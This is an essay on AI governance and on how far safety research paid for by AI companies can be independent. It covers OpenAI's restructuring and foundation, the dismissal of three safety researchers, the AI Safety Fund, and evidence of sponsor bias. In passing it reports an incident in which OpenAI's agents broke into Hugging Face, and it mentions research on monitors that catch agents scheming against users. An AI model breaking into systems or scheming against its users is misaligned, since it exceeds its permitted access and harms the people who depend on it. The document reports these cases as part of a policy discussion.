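Burnham's government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could protect British companies from rules their competitors don't face. But it means any country that delays agreement at the G20 also delays British legislation, including the right of access that the AI Security Institute lacks. Britain would do better to pursue both at once, since a national law would give its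 negotiators a working example for other countries to copy.

In a parallel French effort, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It cites the September call but relies on cooperation and existing frameworks.

Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has suggested a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders created that board in April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Its members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its recommendations take effect only when countries put them into their own rules. Since 2013 it has been a non-profit association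 under Swiss law, and it gets most of its money from the Bank for International Settlements. An AI version could start quickly in the same form, but governments would still control it, and it would have no inspectors of its own.

The financial board built on an older forum, and a crisis pushed its members to act quickly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. Frightened governments might then accept almost any design, and a bad one could become permanent. Countries that want an authority could prepare by agreeing now on a draft treaty that separates inspectors from builders and ends the authority's powers on a set date unless members renew them.

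## OpenAI's non-profit and research paid for by AI companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It is now a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, controlled by a non-profit foundation that owns about a quarter of it. Its history shows how a non-profit's power can change once its work needs a lot of private money. Outside researchers who accept grants from AI companies face the same problem on a smaller scale.

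### Why people trust non-profits

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed what *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. He argued that they are useful in cases of "contract failure", when people can't tell whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief. A donor who pays for food in a distant country will probably never see it arrive, so a company could deliver less and keep the difference. A non-profit's managers can't pay the difference out as profit, which gives them less reason to cheat.

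Funders of safety research often cannot tell how carefully it was done. Suppose a government pays a laboratory to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, and the laboratory reports that it found none. The report might look much the same after two weeks of easy tests as after six months of careful searching. Owners who could keep the money saved would have a reason to prefer the easy tests. This argument for non-profits is weaker when the research produces a mathematical proof or a piece of software, because other experts can check those themselves.

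*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that contract failure explains why donors choose non-profits but not why customers do. A developer that pays someone to test its model is a customer, and it may want a lenient tester. A non-profit that depended on such fees could lose them by being strict.

A more recent law article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong way to judge trustworthiness. One reason to agree is that managers on fixed salaries may gain little from cheating but also little from doing excellent work.

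Even if Hansmann is right, the ban on distributing profits protects only the donors' money. A director who needs next year's grant still has a reason not to publish results that the donors dislike.

### How OpenAI's non-profit took on investors

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it had no shareholders, so its board answered to nobody with a financial stake. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by 2019 it had received only about $130 million in donations, and training larger models was becoming far more expensive.

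That year the non-profit created a company in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose board still controlled the company. Investors had no vote. But the laboratory now depended on them to fund its next model, and its staff would become richer if the company grew.

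The board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

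The directors did not give safety as their reason for dismissing the chief executive, so the dispute was not clearly between safety and profit. But the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff will follow him to another company, and OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want theirs back.

Investors then began to make their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion and could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A later $40 billion round, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required.

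OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's control of the company, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the company became a public-benefit corporation and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said the foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

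The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for an ordinary stake of about 26%. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had added up to $1 trillion, that investors would have been paid first, and that the foundation's stake stays at 26%:

| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
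| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the new arrangement is better for the foundation if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, investors and staff receive money that would have gone to the foundation under the old arrangement. The founders of the capped company had wanted to protect the public's share in that case, where AI creates enormous wealth.

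The attorneys general secured 20 concessions in return for allowing the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised it. In the campaign's view, the most important concession requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. For other decisions, they may also weigh shareholders' interests.

The officials could bargain because a charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. Non-profit status therefore protected the mission, but public officials had to enforce it.

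### What the foundation can do

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a special class of share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The company's articles of incorporation do not define that phrase, so if managers wanted to cut a model's testing from six weeks to four because a competitor was about to release its own, they could treat the choice as commercial and never ask the foundation.

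The foundation has a safety and security committee that can halt a release. When the new structure began, though, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The overlap keeps them well informed, but it means they are checking decisions they may have helped to make.

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially submitted paperwork for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The Fortune commentary calls for regulators to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI explains the risks in its governance. Public shareholders might sue if the foundation delayed a profitable model, although clear disclosure would make it harder for them to claim they had not been warned.

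The foundation's holding was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets. That figure includes $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets.

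Claw Times (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has since pledged much more, at least $1 billion in grants over a year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. That is still only about 0.6% of its 2025 holding. US law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also can't easily sell its shares while OpenAI is unlisted.

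Part of the money will go to safety research. The OpenAI Foundation says it wants to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing safety problems or detecting them early. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, leads this work. He knows the field well, but he may have to decide whether to fund people who think his old company's models are unsafe.

The foundation's investments create a larger conflict. If a grantee's findings reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation's existing shares would lose about $14 billion, which is 56 times the $250 million it may give to AI safety in 2026. The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling most of its shares after a listing and investing the money elsewhere, but it would then gain less from the company's future growth.

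### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits of independence are even clearer for a company's own employees. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in a dispute over information they had shared with outsiders.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

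The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

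They sent their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and mission advisers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while giving an investigator useful information, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI treated similar cases. The letter is weak evidence about the wider staff, since its writers had already left and had reason to be angry.

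The dispute does show that OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. A researcher subject to all three powers is not independent, even if the company uses them fairly. Owning shares in the company can add to the pressure on staff. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, although the company said it had never done so.

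The foundation could have an outside lawyer review the three cases and publish a summary without the confidential details. For future cases, a developer and its outside investigators could agree in writing on what employees may tell the investigators. Employees would know the limits before they spoke, and the developer would find it harder to reinterpret the rules.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can also pay researchers who work elsewhere. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, announced the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million.

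The fund made its first grants in April 2024, six months after the announcement. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit outside the AI industry, administered it and approached the first grantees directly. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the results would be public, but the fund would support only research on models already deployed. It therefore couldn't pay anyone to look for dangers in models that developers were still training or using only internally.

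Later rounds were open to applicants. In *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for research on AI agents, the AI Safety Fund's administrator offered up to $500,000 for projects lasting up to a year. Evaluators would judge proposals on criteria including likely impact, feasibility, technical skill, plans for peer review and handling of security-sensitive findings. Applicants had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy and either plan for open publication or explain why it would be harmful.

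The call described the fund as independent of its funders and said that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. This protects applicants better than the Alignment Project's written terms do, since each of that project's funders may score proposals by its own criteria. But the companies still had some role, since a launch notice reproduced by Granted AI says that Meridian would draw on the "technical and operational expertise" of the Forum's members.

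In June 2025 the fund's outside administrator, Meridian, announced that it was closing, and the contributors' own association, the Forum, began to manage the fund. The Forum is a non-profit, as trade associations usually are, so the change affected the fund's independence without moving it to a for-profit company.

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is measuring how much AI tools help people in cyber-security work. Such projects need some knowledge of security threats, but the fund can't give researchers the classified information that a government institute can.

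The announcement came more than ten months after applications for the agent call closed, compared with about five months for the Alignment Project. Meridian's closure may have caused some of the delay, but the comparison still suggests that company money does not guarantee speed.

### What happens to research when companies pay

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsors' influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, brought together 75 papers. Each paper compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

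The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would too. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

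Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap, because company-sponsored studies were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A company can run a careful trial and still choose a weak competing drug for the comparison. It may also succeed for a more innocent reason, such as testing only drugs that already look promising. But the written conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less often, which the quality of the drug can't explain.

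Mixed funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor (279 of 303), compared with 80% of trials funded by industry and others together (85 of 106). The trials also differed in other ways, so the co-funders may not have caused the difference.

Industry funding doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs showed larger effects in studies without industry sponsorship. Industry-sponsored papers still had favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28, though chance could explain that difference. A drug company has good reason to want accurate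 results before it starts an expensive human trial. An AI developer may likewise want accurate tests for its own use while preferring to publish flattering results.

Studies of AI research have so far measured how often companies fund or co-write papers better than how much they influence the findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Counting authors instead of funding gives a higher figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers on natural language processing had at least one author from a company, as did more than a third of those from 2024.

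Company researchers also choose somewhat different subjects from academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while research on bias had moved mainly to universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medical use and legal liability, so commercial interests can't be the whole explanation. One obstacle both groups share is that companies don't release their records of how people use their models.

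*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how sponsors affect a field. It searched 295 articles in leading journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft and found them for 49% of the articles, although readers could identify them in only 20%. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

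The study can't show whether the companies changed researchers' interests or funded people whose interests already suited them. The second can shift the balance of published research without anyone changing their mind or acting dishonestly. Suppose 50 researchers study users' mistakes and 50 study flaws in the product, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of the first group, who start publishing two papers a year each. The first topic's share rises from half to 70 of 120 papers, or 58%.

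None of these studies tests whether company-funded AI safety research reaches conclusions that suit the company. The medical figures shouldn't be applied directly to this research, because a drug trial usually tests whether one product works, while much alignment research has no product to promote. Every developer might also welcome a method for detecting deception.

The comparison fits better when a company pays for a test of its own model. The company can influence which questions the testers ask, how many attempts they allow and which model they compare it with. Drug trials have safeguards that AI tests mostly lack, such as public registration before the trial begins. But once a model is on sale, outsiders can often repeat an AI test in a few days, and doing so is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial.

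### What companies can offer

Refusing all company support would deprive safety researchers of valuable resources. Frontier developers have models, compute and skilled staff. Strauss and colleagues point out that these companies also have records outsiders can't recreate, including users' conversations, safety incidents and internal test results.

Company money may also make academics more productive. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) describes a 2005 study in which industry-funded academics published more, and their funding let them study more novel topics. However, companies may have chosen to fund academics who were already the most productive.

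Speed is another advantage. A developer can give a researcher access to a model in an afternoon, if it wants to, while a new public supercomputer takes years to build. Faster access can let safety researchers find a flaw before the model is released.

Of the things the companies provide, money is the easiest to get elsewhere. A government could replace the whole AI Safety Fund for $10 million, but it can't buy access that a developer refuses to give. It would make sense for governments and charities to pay researchers' salaries while companies supplied models, compute and technical help. Researchers would then still depend on the companies for access, but not for their jobs.

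### Safeguards for company money

If companies do pay, a funder can choose among several protections:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind pooling, in which companies pay into one fund without seeing applications or choosing grantees | A company rewarding friendly researchers | All the companies wanting to avoid the same subject |
| An endowment invested outside the AI industry | A company threatening to stop paying | Poor decisions by the trustees |
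| Guaranteed publication | A company suppressing finished results | Nobody funding the awkward question |
| A compulsory levy | A company leaving when it dislikes the results | Lobbying over the rate, or interference by the government that collects it |

Blind pooling works best when contributors have different interests. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston that studies air pollution, has used a related arrangement since 1980. It has usually received half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from motor manufacturers. One committee oversees the research, another reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors.

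A shared research fund can go wrong when every contributor wants the same answer. From 1954, American tobacco companies jointly paid for a research council with respected scientific advisers, but much of its work avoided the question of whether smoking caused disease. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares that history with technology companies' funding of AI ethics research. The comparison can be unfair to AI developers, some of which publish serious warnings about their own products. But developers could all prefer research on better safeguards to research on whether they should stop building more powerful models. A shared fund for AI safety therefore needs contributors from outside the industry, and those contributors should appoint most of the people who choose the grants.

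Even an endowment that a company has already paid for gives researchers little protection if the trustees keep it in the company's shares, as the OpenAI Foundation does for now. A levy doesn't require a huge initial gift. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a 0.1% levy on compute and infrastructure would raise about $40 million a year from that company alone, slightly more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

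Disclosure is easier than any of these, and Bosten and Kleinberg recommend making a statement of interests compulsory in language-processing research. But somebody has to check the statements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties for 42% of 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests.

A guarantee that researchers can publish should come first, because a funder can write it into a contract immediately. The company could have 60 days to object to dangerous details, as security agencies might with a public institute, but an outside expert should settle any disagreement. Researchers should also register their main tests before running them, so that readers can see if one with an embarrassing result is left out. The contract should also guarantee access to the model until the project ends. Otherwise, a company that can't block a paper could still stop the research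 by closing the researcher's account.
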